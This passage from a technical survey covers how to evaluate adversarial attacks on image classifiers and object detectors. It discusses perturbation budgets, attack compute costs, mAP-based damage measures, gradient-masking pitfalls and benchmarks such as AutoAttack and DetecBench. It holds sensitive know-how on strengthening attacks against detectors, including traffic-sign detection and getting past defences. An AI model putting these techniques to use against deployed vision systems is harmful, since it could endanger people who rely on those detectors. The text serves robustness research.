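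Multiplying the L2 budget by the ratio of the image sides keeps the RMS change per value constant. For example, a budget of 0.5 on a 32-pixel image becomes 10 on a 640-pixel image. Testers can also divide the L2 length by $\sqrt{n}$ to get the RMS change directly, which gives them the same measure for every image size. Equal RMS changes are still not equally hard to resist, because a larger image gives the attacker more values to change.

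The tester also has to state the resolution at which the measurement applies. Chow and colleagues attacked YOLOv3 at 416 by 416 pixels and then resized the attacked images. The detector's mAP was 0.56 percent at the original size, 11.02 percent at 448 by 448 and 25.26 percent at 352 by 352.

### Damage against epsilon

The tester runs the same attack at several values of epsilon and plots the detector's mAP at each, starting with the clean score at epsilon zero. A single epsilon gives only one point on this curve.

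A curve of damage against epsilon shows how the gap between attacks changes with the budget. In Choi and Tian's objectness attacks on KITTI, PGD did about four times as much damage as FGSM at an epsilon of 2 out of 255, but only about twice as much at 8. PGD had already done three quarters of its damage at 2, the smallest budget they tried, so a test of an undefended detector should include budgets of 1 and below.

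Model rankings can also change with epsilon. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ranked defended classifiers at values of epsilon other than the one a standard leaderboard uses. Under the L-infinity norm on ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places. Under the L2 norm on CIFAR-10, 17 models moved by at least five places.

A smallest-perturbation attack can go on the same plot. It returns a distance $d(x)$ for each image $x$, and the share of images that survive a budget of $\epsilon$ is the share with a larger distance:

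$$\rho(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{1}\left[d(x) > \epsilon\right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of test images, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If five images have distances of 0.002, 0.004, 0.004, 0.010 and 0.030, then 40 percent survive at an epsilon of 0.004. One run of the attack gives the whole curve, while FGSM, BIM and PGD need a separate run for every point. For a classifier, images already misclassified get a distance of zero, so the curve starts at the clean accuracy.

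For a detector, this formula gives the share of images on which the attack does not cause a failure, as the tester defines it, rather than mAP. To get an mAP curve, the tester can score the detector at each epsilon on a test set that contains the attacked image where its distance is within epsilon and the clean image otherwise. This understates what an attacker could do. When an attacked image is just over the limit, the clean image replaces it, although a slightly smaller perturbation might already hide some objects. When it is well under the limit, a larger perturbation could do more damage, but the attack does not search for one.

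The conversion also works in the other direction, by searching for the smallest epsilon at which a fixed-budget attack meets the same definition of failure. Cinà and colleagues used ten search steps per image, starting from 1/255 under the L-infinity norm. Both kinds of attack then produce distances, and the only drawback is the computing time for the search.

### Counting passes

FGSM takes one pass per image. BIM and Auto-PGD take $T$ passes, where $T$ is the number of steps, and PGD with $R$ random starts takes $T \times R$. Searching over epsilon multiplies the attack's number of passes by the number of search steps.

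Carlini-Wagner's total number of iterations is the number of values of $c$ it tries times the iterations for each. L-BFGS also runs several iterations for each value of $c$, but its optimiser may evaluate the loss several times per iteration while searching for a good step length, so the number of evaluations is a better measure of its computation than the number of iterations.

Papers use very different settings for Carlini-Wagner, but a table would label them all "C&W". Carlini and Wagner's own comparison of losses took 200,000 passes per image. *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (2020) tested its defence on CIFAR-10 with nine values of the attack's constant c and at most 100 iterations for each, or at most 900 iterations per image.

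Running too few iterations can change a conclusion. *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017) ran the attack on handwritten digits against networks restricted to binary values. Adversarial training seemed to help these networks considerably at 10 to 100 iterations, but at 1,000 the benefit was within random error. The 1,000-iteration runs took about a hundred times as long as training the networks from scratch.

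Software libraries add differences of their own. The manual for CleverHans, *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), suggests fixing $c$ to save time, which removes the outer loop and with it the search for the smallest perturbation. IBM's toolkit, described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), replaces Adam with gradient descent and a line search that repeatedly halves or doubles the step, so one of its iterations can take several runs of the network. Cinà and colleagues also found Carlini-Wagner code that computes the gradients of the two logits separately and so needs two backward runs per step. The reliable method is theirs: wrap the model in a counter and record every forward and backward run. (They count the two separately, so their limit of 2,000 equals 1,000 passes.)

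Attacks with equal counts can still use the computation differently. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox runs Auto-PGD from five random starts by default, while the original code uses one. The two versions were compared under the same limit in an L1 test on CIFAR-10. The L1 norm is the sum of all absolute changes. The version with five starts used up its runs before it reached small budgets, and its optimality score was about 26 percent, compared with 90.9 percent for the original.

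For attacks without a hard limit on perturbation size, the number of steps also affects how large the perturbation gets. Pham and colleagues settled on 120 iterations for their attack on YOLOv8 and note that the distortion keeps growing as the attack runs. Stopping earlier gives a cleaner image but a weaker attack, so a comparison has to report both the perturbation size and the number of steps.

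### From passes to hours

Cilloni and colleagues timed attacks on Faster R-CNN using an RTX 3070 graphics card, excluding the time to load and move images. FGSM took 139 milliseconds per image and five-step PGD took 705, or 141 per step. Their focused attack took 136 to 139 milliseconds with one step and 672 to 691 with five. This reduced the time by at most 5 percent, because the whole network still has to run forwards and backwards however few outputs enter the loss. They nevertheless describe the method as "significantly faster" in their abstract.

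The next table gives calculated times for 5,000 images, the size of COCO's 2017 validation set. Each time is 139 milliseconds multiplied by the number of passes per image and by 5,000, except in the five-step PGD row, which uses the measured 705 milliseconds per image.

| Attack and setting | Passes per image | Time for 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 12 minutes |
| PGD, 5 steps | 5 | 59 minutes |
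| BIM or PGD, 10 steps | 10 | 1.9 hours |
| PGD, 20 steps, 5 starts | 100 | 19 hours |
| Carlini-Wagner, 9 searches of 100 iterations | 900 | 7.2 days |
| PGD, 100 steps, 10 values of epsilon | 1,000 | 8 days |
| Carlini-Wagner or L-BFGS, 9 searches of 1,000 evaluations | 9,000 | 72 days |
| Carlini-Wagner, 20 searches of 10,000 iterations | 200,000 | 4.4 years |

The long runs would be shorter if the attack stopped early on easy images or if the card processed several images at once. Run time also depends on the detector. Including loading time, one focused step took 34 milliseconds on SSD300 and 171 on Faster R-CNN. At 34 milliseconds per pass, the 72 days would shrink to about 18. Testing 500 images instead of 5,000 would cut the time by another factor of ten.

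*Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017) used only 100 ImageNet images because the Carlini-Wagner attack was slow. It reports about 5 minutes per image for the L2 version and 40 minutes for the L-infinity version.

Newer timings on detectors vary widely. Nguyen and colleagues ran their own version of TOG on COCO with an older card, a GTX 1080, at an epsilon of 10/255:

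| Detector | Clean mAP | One step: mAP | One step: seconds | Ten steps: mAP | Ten steps: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 58.10 | 48.30 | 0.80 | 25.80 | 3.86 |
| YOLOv3 | 52.80 | 45.00 | 0.31 | 21.70 | 0.85 |

Ten steps took only about three to five times as long as one, so each measurement probably includes some time per image that doesn't depend on the number of steps.

*On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* (2024) reports about an hour for 200 images on a V100 card, or 18 seconds per image. Its full experiment covered five detectors, three attacks, four step counts and two norms, with 20 batches of images for each combination, and took 100 days of computing on one card. The computing time for a damage curve multiplies in the same way. The attack also takes most of the computing time in adversarial training. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial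 Fine-Tuning*, generating the attacked images took 85 to 99 percent of the time per batch. DINO, a transformer, was the slowest detector in that paper, at up to 6.15 seconds per batch.

Running time is a poor way to compare attacks from different papers, and even within one paper it depends on the code. In the L-infinity test on CIFAR-10 by Cinà and colleagues, PGD from one library and BIM from another made almost the same number of forward and backward passes, about 1,000 of each, but PGD took 282 seconds and BIM took 692. Carlini-Wagner used a similar total number of passes and took 2,314 seconds. Papers should therefore report the number of passes, and add the time and hardware for readers planning a test.

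### What TOG, DAG, RAP and UEA cost

In 2020, Chow and colleagues measured the damage, computing time and perturbation size of four detector attacks: TOG, DAG, RAP and UEA. None is FGSM, BIM or Carlini-Wagner in its original form, but TOG applies PGD's steps to a detector loss, and DAG lowers the class margins of region proposals until they change label. RAP attacks the region proposal network of a two-stage detector, lowering objectness and pushing the proposed boxes off their objects. UEA trains a separate network to produce perturbations, so it needs no gradient from the detector after training.

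The tests ran on an RTX 2080 SUPER. The time under attack includes the final detection. SSIM, or structural similarity, compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. L0 is the share of pixels changed. The L2 column gives the perturbation's L2 length divided by the number of pixels, in thousandths.

| Attack | Detector | Clean mAP | Attacked mAP | Seconds, clean | Seconds, attacked | L-infinity | L2 | L0 | SSIM |
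|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOG | YOLOv3, Darknet53 | 83.43 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.031 | 0.083 | 0.984 | 0.875 |
| TOG | YOLOv3, MobileNet | 71.84 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.031 | 0.083 | 0.978 | 0.876 |
| TOG | SSD300 | 76.11 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.031 | 0.120 | 0.975 | 0.879 |
| TOG | SSD512 | 79.83 | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.031 | 0.070 | 0.974 | 0.869 |
| TOG | Faster R-CNN | 67.37 | 2.64 | 0.14 | 1.68 | 0.031 | 0.058 | 0.976 | 0.862 |
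| UEA | Faster R-CNN | 67.37 | 18.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.343 | 0.191 | 0.959 | 0.652 |
| RAP | Faster R-CNN | 67.37 | 4.78 | 0.14 | 4.04 | 0.082 | 0.010 | 0.531 | 0.994 |
| DAG | Faster R-CNN | 67.37 | 3.56 | 0.14 | 7.99 | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.493 | 0.999 |

All rows are for Pascal VOC. On COCO, TOG took 1.02 seconds per image against YOLOv3 with Darknet53, and its perturbations were almost the same size as on VOC, with an SSIM of 0.872.

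The L2 column is misleading for comparing detectors because it divides L2 length by the number of pixels. L2 length grows only with the square root of the number of values, so the division makes perturbations of large images look small. TOG therefore appears to have changed images for SSD300 twice as much as images for Faster R-CNN. Multiplying by the number of pixels gives L2 lengths of about 10.8 for SSD300 (300 by 300 pixels) and 20.9 for Faster R-CNN (600 by 600). The RMS change per value is then between 0.020 and 0.021 on every detector, or about two thirds of TOG's budget.

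Chow and colleagues call TOG the most powerful of the four attacks because it left the lowest mAP on Faster R-CNN. It beat DAG by 0.92 points, but another table in the paper lists DAG's mAP as 2.84 at the same resolution, which would reduce the lead to 0.2 points. DAG's perturbations were smaller by every measure, with an L2 norm roughly one-thirtieth of TOG's. The paper doesn't test TOG at DAG's perturbation size, which a fair comparison of strength would require. On these numbers, TOG was nearly five times faster, DAG's perturbations were far less visible, and both attacks lowered mAP by about the same amount.

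DAG's small perturbations were also more fragile than TOG's. When Chow and colleagues resized the attacked images from 600 by 600 pixels to 500 by 500, Faster R-CNN's mAP recovered to 46.58 under DAG but only to 15.07 under TOG.

TOG ran for 10 iterations, while DAG and RAP needed more than 30. DAG and RAP took 8 and 4 seconds per image respectively here, but in an earlier evaluation that Nguyen and colleagues cite, they made between 50 and 100 queries and took at least a minute per image. UEA's 0.17 seconds per image excludes the time to train its network, which Cilloni and colleagues put at several days. If training takes three days, UEA takes less total time than TOG on Faster R-CNN only after about 170,000 images.

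Matching epsilon and the number of steps may not be enough to make two results comparable. On COCO, the original TOG reduced YOLOv3's mAP from 54.16 to 3.52 in ten steps with an epsilon of 0.031 (8/255). The version by Nguyen and colleagues also took ten steps and had a larger epsilon of 10/255, but left mAP at 21.70. They rewrote the attack for a different software framework and different trained weights, and a difference in step size could also explain much of the gap.

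## Measuring the damage and recognising a failed attack

If mAP stays high under attack, the detector may be resisting the attack, the attack may contain a mistake, or the damage may be of a kind that barely lowers mAP. To tell these apart, a tester needs more than one measure of damage and some checks on the attack.

### Scores, percentages and thresholds

The basic result is a pair of scores, mAP on the clean images and mAP on the attacked ones. Nguyen and colleagues add the percentage drop, because different pretrained versions of the same detector start from different clean scores:

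$$\text{drop} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{mAP}_{\text{attacked}}}{\text{mAP}_{\text{clean}}}\right) \times 100\%$$

The percentage drop in mAP does not show how accurate a detector remains under attack, so the scores before and after the attack are still needed. A detector that falls from 60 to 40 loses a third of its mAP and one that falls from 20 to 15 loses a quarter, but the first is still much more accurate after the attack.

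Percentage drops are also easy to miscalculate. In one attack reported by Nguyen and colleagues, the mAP of Faster R-CNN fell from 58.10 to 45.00. They list this as a drop of 14.77 percent, but it is 22.5 percent. Dividing by the clean score of YOLOv3, the other detector in the test, gives 14.77 percent.

Comparing AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 with COCO's AP, which is averaged over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, helps distinguish misplaced boxes from missing ones. If an attack shifts every box of a perfect detector until its IoU is 0.67, AP at 0.5 stays at 100 percent, but COCO's AP falls to 40 percent because the boxes pass only four of the ten thresholds. An attack that makes the detector miss half the objects would lower both scores to about 50 percent.

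COCO also reports results by object size. Small objects cover less than 32 by 32 pixels, and large ones more than 96 by 96. Nguyen and colleagues tested 26 models against perturbations made on other detectors. On older designs such as Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, the percentage drop was 10 to 20 points greater for small objects than for larger ones. The gap was smaller on newer designs.

Part of such a gap can come from how the score is calculated. Detectors usually start with a lower AP on small objects, and a loss of 5 points is 25 percent of an AP of 20 but only 10 percent of an AP of 50. The same shift in position also lowers IoU more for small boxes. Moving a box 5 pixels sideways lowers its IoU to 0.60 if it is 20 pixels square, but only to 0.95 if it is 200 pixels square.

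### False boxes that AP ignores

Take an image with two objects of the same class. The table gives AP as the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Output of the detector | AP |
|---|---|
| Both objects found, no false boxes | 1 |
| One object found, no false boxes | 0.5 |
| Both found, one false box ranked above them | 0.67 |
| Both found, ten false boxes ranked above them | 0.17 |
| Both found, any number of false boxes ranked below them | 1 |

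(The version of AP with eleven recall levels gives 0.55 in the second row and the same values elsewhere.)

With $n$ false boxes ranked above both objects, precision at the second object is $2/(n+2)$. False boxes ranked below both objects do not lower AP, because recall is already complete. If the two real objects are detected with a confidence of 0.9 and an attack adds 100 false boxes at 0.4, AP stays at 1, even though a car that reacts to every box above 0.3 would brake for objects that are not there.

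A full test ranks all boxes of a class together across every image. A false box lowers the score only if it outranks boxes around real objects somewhere in the test set, so the same kind of attack can produce very different scores. Fabrication left YOLOv3 with an mAP of 0.25 percent in the original tests of TOG, but in the version by Nguyen and colleagues it did the least damage of the three variants they ran. The drops below are recalculated from their mAP scores.

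| Ten-step attack | Faster R-CNN: mAP | Drop | YOLOv3: mAP | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.10 | | 52.80 | |
| Untargeted | 25.80 | 55.6% | 21.70 | 58.9% |
| Vanishing | 40.20 | 30.8% | 32.10 | 39.2% |
| Fabrication | 45.00 | 22.5% | 38.30 | 27.5% |

These scores cannot show whether the fabrication attack invented few boxes or a great many with low confidence.

A fall in mAP does not prove that objects disappeared, because duplicate boxes, poorly placed boxes and wrong labels also lower it. *BadDet+* (2026), which studies detectors that an attacker tampered with during training, calls mAP "a poor proxy for disappearance" for this reason.

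Damage can also be measured by counting detections and errors at a fixed confidence threshold. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) lists the share of objects that the detector misses completely after the attack, the fall in correct detections and the rise in false ones. The threshold should be the one the detector will use in operation.

### Success rates with different meanings

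For a classifier, the attack success rate is the share of images that the attack causes the classifier to mislabel within the perturbation budget. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that this rate depends heavily on the epsilon chosen. For detectors, the definition of success also varies.

DPAttack, a patch attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested, succeeds only if it removes every box in the image. For an attack to succeed in *One Object, Multiple Lies* (2025), the detector must report a box with the attacker's chosen label at the original object's position. The correct label need not disappear, and as *BadDet+* points out, a detector can report both labels for the same object.

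Other papers measure the detector's confidence in individual objects. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026), a person carrying an adversarial patch has to evade detection. The confidence threshold is 0.5 for detectors with a fixed list of classes and 0.3 for those that accept any class name as text. *AdvMTO* (2026) inserts an adversarial traffic cone into driving scenes and counts the cases where the cone's confidence score falls below 0.3. It includes only the 181 of 450 placements in which all three tested detectors recognised the unaltered cone. *ARMOR* (2026) uses no threshold and reports the average confidence on the real objects.

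One set of results can therefore give several success rates. Suppose an attacker tries to hide the stop sign in each of 100 images. In the clean images, 80 signs score above 0.5 and 20 score below 0.3. After the attack, 20 of the 80 still score above 0.5, 20 score between 0.3 and 0.5, and 40 score below 0.3. The 20 signs that began below 0.3 stay there. Among the 80 signs that the detector found in the clean images, the success rate is 75 percent at a threshold of 0.5 and 50 percent at 0.3. If the tester counts all 100 images, including the 20 signs that the detector missed before the attack, the rate at 0.5 is 80 percent.

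Nguyen and colleagues left success rates out of their comparison for this reason. A rate is useful within one study that states its rule, its threshold and the objects it counts, but rates from papers with different rules cannot be ranked.

### How an attack run goes wrong

Many attacks fail because of gradient masking, where the model's gradients are useless for finding a damaging perturbation. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine classifier defences from one conference and found that seven relied on it. The gradients in these seven were missing or incorrect, varied at random, or were too small or too large to use. New attacks in the paper defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

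An ordinary detector can cause similar trouble without any defence, because the confidence threshold, the selection of top-scoring proposals and NMS all make yes-or-no decisions about boxes. A tiny pixel change usually alters none of these decisions, so they contribute no gradient, and neither do the rejected boxes. An attack on the final output therefore works only on the boxes the detector currently reports. The loss usually falls, then jumps back up when a previously rejected box replaces a hidden one. The gradient may also be zero over the whole image. Computing the loss on the candidate boxes before filtering avoids both problems.

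Some steps cannot be bypassed, such as a defence that cleans the image first. For these, Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the step normally on the forward pass and replaces it with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. If a step $g$ barely changes the image, the approximation can simply pass the gradient through:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\,\big|_{z=g(x)}$$

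The gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. Using the approximation on the forward pass as well was far less effective or failed entirely.

Switching a detector to training mode to get its loss causes a different fault. In torchvision, a widely used software library, detectors return losses in training mode and boxes in evaluation mode, but training mode also changes how the network behaves. Dropout layers set values to zero at random, batch normalisation uses statistics from the current images instead of stored averages, and Faster R-CNN computes its loss on a random sample of proposals. The attack then targets a network that differs from the one under test, and computing the loss twice on the same image may give different values.

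Batch normalisation in training mode also updates its stored averages on every pass, which can damage the detector itself and make a weak attack look strong. The tester can detect this by scoring the clean images again after the run, since their mAP should be unchanged. The remedy is to keep dropout and batch normalisation in evaluation mode while computing the loss, and to average the gradient over several samples of proposals.

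An attack can succeed on the image in memory but fail once the image is saved or resized, because 8-bit rounding and resizing can remove the perturbation. The tester should therefore reload the saved images, run them through the detector's full input pipeline, and measure mAP and perturbation size again.

Sometimes the loss rises steadily while mAP hardly moves. Suppose a detector has 10,000 empty candidate boxes and an attack raises the objectness of each from 0.01 to 0.2. This adds about 0.21 to the loss per candidate, or 2,100 in total before any weighting. Hiding a real object by lowering its objectness from 0.9 to 0.1 adds only 2.2. But with a confidence threshold of 0.25, none of the 10,000 candidates appears in the output. With a lower threshold, they would rank below the real objects and so would not lower AP. Plotting each loss term beside the number of correct and false detections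 shows which terms the attack is increasing and whether the detections change as a result. Cilloni and colleagues describe a related problem, in which the gradients from different boxes cancel out at the same pixels.

Finally, some testers make perturbations on a classifier and then feed the perturbed images to a detector. This is a transfer attack, even if the tester knows the detector's weights. The mistake is easy to make because popular attack libraries such as Torchattacks and Foolbox focus on classification, as *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* notes. Transfer attacks can be much weaker than white-box attacks, even when both networks are detectors. In a test by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack lowered the mAP of a small YOLOv3 model by 43.38 percent using that model's own gradients, but by only 4.41 percent on average using perturbations made on other detectors. A paper that reports a white-box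 attack should state which network's gradients it used.

### Checking the attack

Changing a single attack setting can greatly change how robust a defence appears. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* reported an AP of 41.5 percent under an attack on the class loss. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* repeated the test with the released code and weights at the same epsilon of 8/255, changing only the PGD step size from epsilon to a quarter of epsilon. AP fell to 0.7 percent, below the 1.3 percent of an undefended SSD. The defence relied on a component that recognises attacked images, but this component worked only against large perturbations, so several small steps got past it.

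The checks for classifier attacks in Athalye et al. and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also apply to detectors, with small changes.

An iterative attack has failed if it does no more damage than a single step with the same loss and budget. The EBAD attack failed this way in tests by Nguyen and colleagues, where a single step lowered YOLOv3's mAP by 25.75 percent and ten steps lowered it by only 21.97 percent. They observed that the average perturbation shrank from the full budget of 10/255 to about 5/255 during the run. An attack should keep the most damaging image it has found instead of the last one, but many libraries don't do this, according to Cinà and colleagues.

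Adding steps must not weaken the attack. Cilloni and colleagues found that going beyond five steps reduced the damage at small budgets, and they concluded that many small perturbations work less well than a few larger ones. But their step size shrank as the number of steps grew, so the test doesn't separate the effect of step count from that of step size. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends doubling the number of steps until the result stops changing. For classifiers attacked with a budget of 8/255, it says this generally takes fewer than 100 or 1,000 steps.

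Damage must also grow with epsilon, and a very large epsilon must destroy detection. At an epsilon of 0.5 on the 0 to 1 scale, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey, which contains no objects. An untargeted attack that leaves a useful mAP at that epsilon is broken. The test takes one run on a few images and needs no knowledge of the detector.

Gradients should give the attacker an advantage over methods that do not use them. If random noise or a perturbation from another model does more damage at the same epsilon, the attack is probably following a masked gradient. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying at least 100,000 random points per image, which takes a lot of computation on a detector. A single run with random noise takes much less, and Nguyen and colleagues included one as a baseline.

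When a tester runs several attacks, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends taking the worst result for each image rather than the worst average. If one attack hides every object in half the images and another does the same in the other half, each leaves an mAP of about 50 percent. An attacker who picks the more effective attack for each image reduces mAP to zero. For a detector, the tester can keep the version of each image with the fewest correct detections and compute mAP on the resulting set.

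An attack that passes all these checks may still be weak. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns that a useless defence could probably satisfy the paper's whole list.

### AutoAttack and the search for a detector equivalent

Classifier researchers reduced the scope for such mistakes by adopting a standard test. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack in 2020 from four attacks:

- Auto-PGD, which adapts its own step size, on the cross-entropy loss
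- Auto-PGD on a second loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation, also aimed at nine wrong classes
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The three gradient attacks take 100 steps per run, and the user has no settings to tune.

The second loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), protects against one form of gradient masking. In its basic form, it is

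$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 5 and the others have 3 and 1, the loss is −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves both the decision and this loss unchanged. The gradient of cross-entropy, by contrast, can vanish when the logits are that large, as it did under defensive distillation.

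Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. The accuracy they measured was lower than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifier defences, then built on it, according to *RobustBlack* (2024).

Stronger attacks than AutoAttack exist. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) selected combinations of attacks automatically and improved on the best known result for 29 of 45 leading defences. AutoAttack is also of little use for comparing undefended models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) used FGSM and PGD instead because AutoAttack left nearly all undefended classifiers with an accuracy below 10 percent.

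Object detection appears to have no accepted equivalent of AutoAttack. *On the Importance of Backbone* rejected AutoAttack because it is slow on detectors and partly specific to classification. AutoAttack's gradient attacks take at least 1,900 passes on an image where they all fail, or more than four minutes at the 139 milliseconds per pass that Cilloni and colleagues measured on Faster R-CNN. Its DLR loss also needs at least three competing logits, which a pedestrian-only detector does not have.

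*On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* instead runs 20-step PGD three times, once each on the class loss, the box loss, and a class-balanced combination of the two. A step size of a quarter of epsilon gave the strongest attack of the four sizes tested. This setup is a sound basis for SSD and Faster R-CNN, but a YOLO detector needs a fourth run on the objectness loss, which caused most of the damage in Choi and Tian's tests.

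DetecBench, the closest thing to a public benchmark, takes the lower of a detector's mAP scores under BIM and PGD. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* points out that running both attacks adds little because they are so similar. DetecBench justifies using generic attacks on the grounds that it aims to rank detectors, not to find their lowest possible scores. However, a ranking is fair only if the attack works about equally well on every design, which a generic loss does not guarantee.

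*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) and *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* standardise tests of visible patches, and AttackBench covers only classifiers. For small perturbations of the whole image, a tester can build a substitute by running Auto-PGD separately on the objectness, class and box losses, adding one attack that uses no gradients, and keeping the most damaging result for each image.

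## What the published comparisons found

Because detectors have no standard attack test, each published comparison uses its own detector, images, loss, perturbation budget and number of steps. To rank the five attacks, a reader has to check which of these a study held constant. Most studies leave out L-BFGS and Carlini-Wagner, but Jain (2023) ran all five attacks on the same detector in *Adversarial Attack on YOLOv5 for Traffic and Road Sign Detection*.

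### One image for each attack

Jain trained YOLOv5 to recognise 29 kinds of traffic sign. The data set had 10,000 images, scaled to 416 by 416 pixels, with 15 percent reserved for testing. However, the results cover only one image per attack. They also include a one-pixel attack and a universal perturbation, which is a single pattern meant to work on any image.

| Attack | Sign in the clean image | Confidence | Output after the attack |
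|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | Stop | 90% | No detection |
| FGSM | Traffic signal | 60% | No detection |
| BIM | Keep right | 83% | Stop, 88% |
| PGD | Turn right ahead | 93% | No detection |
| Carlini-Wagner | Speed limit 20 km/h | 90% | Speed limit 50 mph, 75% |
| One pixel | Speed limit 30 km/h | 90% | Speed limit 50 mph, 77% |
| Universal | End of speed and passing limits | 88% | No detection |

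The table shows that each method can fool YOLOv5 at least once, but it can't be used to rank them. Each attack was tested on a different sign, and FGSM was tested on the one that the detector was least sure of. An attack that works on only one image in ten could still succeed in a single trial, and the images may have been chosen because the attacks worked on them.

Jain gives no epsilon, number of steps or perturbation size. L-BFGS and Carlini-Wagner are designed to find small perturbations, so without sizes readers can't tell whether they succeeded. The kind of failure each attack caused is not a sound basis for comparison either. BIM and PGD follow the same step rule, so if they used the same loss, the images or the settings caused the wrong label in one row and the missing sign in the other. The abstract states that misclassification rates rise with perturbation size, but the paper contains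 no such rates.

### DetecBench: three attacks on 61 detectors

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* covers far more detectors and fewer attacks. DetecBench, its detection half, has 61 detectors, from Faster R-CNN to recent transformer designs, and 4,087 separate evaluations. These include tests with blur, fog and other ordinary image damage. The attacks are untargeted versions of FGSM, BIM and PGD with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and the main results are for the 5,000 validation images of COCO. (Only two detectors trained on Pascal VOC were available.)

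BIM and PGD take 20 steps of 0.01 and level off after about ten. The paper gives no step size for FGSM, but if it was also 0.01, FGSM used less than a third of its budget. The paper plots the scores under attack without listing their values, and it does not discuss any gap between BIM and PGD.

Computing time probably explains why the benchmark has no smallest-perturbation attack. Running 20 steps each of BIM and PGD on 5,000 images and 61 detectors takes 12.2 million passes. At the 139 milliseconds per pass that Cilloni and colleagues measured on Faster R-CNN, this would take about 20 days on one graphics card. Carlini-Wagner, at a modest 900 passes per image, would take more than a year.

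#### Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack

DetecBench was built to compare detectors, and one of its main questions is whether detectors with a higher clean mAP also keep a higher mAP under attack. It reports a high positive correlation for most detectors under FGSM. For BIM and PGD, it reports "a weak positive correlation" but concludes a few paragraphs later that there is no correlation.

The strength of the attacks could explain the difference. If three detectors score 40, 50 and 60 on clean images and a weak attack lowers each score by 30 percent, they end at 28, 35 and 42, in the same order. A strong attack might leave them at 1, 0.5 and 1.5. Those scores depend on a few images where the attack fell short, so clean accuracy no longer predicts them. A weak correlation under a strong attack may therefore arise simply because every detector's score is close to zero.

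The paper's segmentation results support this explanation. L-infinity attacks at 8/255 made almost every segmentation model fail completely, and the paper calls them too strong for analysing correlations. L2 attacks left more of the score intact, and models with higher clean scores also did better under them. The paper has no L2 results for detectors, so the same check is missing there.

The segmentation model Mask2Former also shows how a fixed attack setting can mislead. In the standard test of 20 PGD steps at 8/255, it seemed slightly more robust than its rivals. When the researchers then ran 40 steps at 2/255, its mean IoU, the usual segmentation score, fell to 0.35 percent, compared with 3.8 percent for a version of SegFormer. They concluded that Mask2Former was "merely harder to attack". The same effect may have influenced the rankings of some of the 61 detectors, since the benchmark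 uses the same 20 steps for all of them.

#### Backbones and model size

A detector's backbone is the base network that turns the image into features. DetecBench compares detectors that use convolutional backbones, such as ResNet and ConvNeXt, to detectors that use Swin, a transformer backbone. The Swin detectors scored only marginally higher under attack. Their advantage was clearer under blur, fog and similar damage, although the larger ConvNeXt-B came close.

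This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the backbone from that of the rest of the detector. The largest Swin model appears only in recent designs such as DINO, DDQ-DETR and GLIP, so a good result could come from the backbone, the newer design or its training. The benchmark also includes six designs, among them Cascade R-CNN and Deformable DETR, with both a ConvNeXt and a Swin backbone of the same size class. Comparing the two versions of each design would be a cleaner test of the backbone because the rest of the design stays fixed.

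Model size had a moderate link with robustness to BIM and PGD but no visible link with robustness to FGSM. The paper lists MM Grounding DINO, DDQ-DETR, GLIP, DINO and RTMDet as designs that combine high clean accuracy with good robustness when they have a large backbone. The evidence for MM Grounding DINO is unclear, because the paper later says that the researchers lacked the computing power to attack it.

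In the paper's example of these failures, PGD made Deformable DETR detect nonexistent objects, whereas blur and fog made it miss most of the real ones.

### BIM and PGD on the same detector

Two smaller studies examine BIM and PGD more closely. *GLH* (2023) introduces a new attack and uses BIM (under the name I-FGSM) and PGD as baselines. The target was YOLOR-CSP, a one-stage detector with a clean AP of 49.2 percent on COCO's 5,000 validation images. Both baselines took ten steps within a perturbation limit of 8/255 and used the same training loss, weighted 0.7 for objectness, 0.05 for the boxes and 0.3 for the classes.

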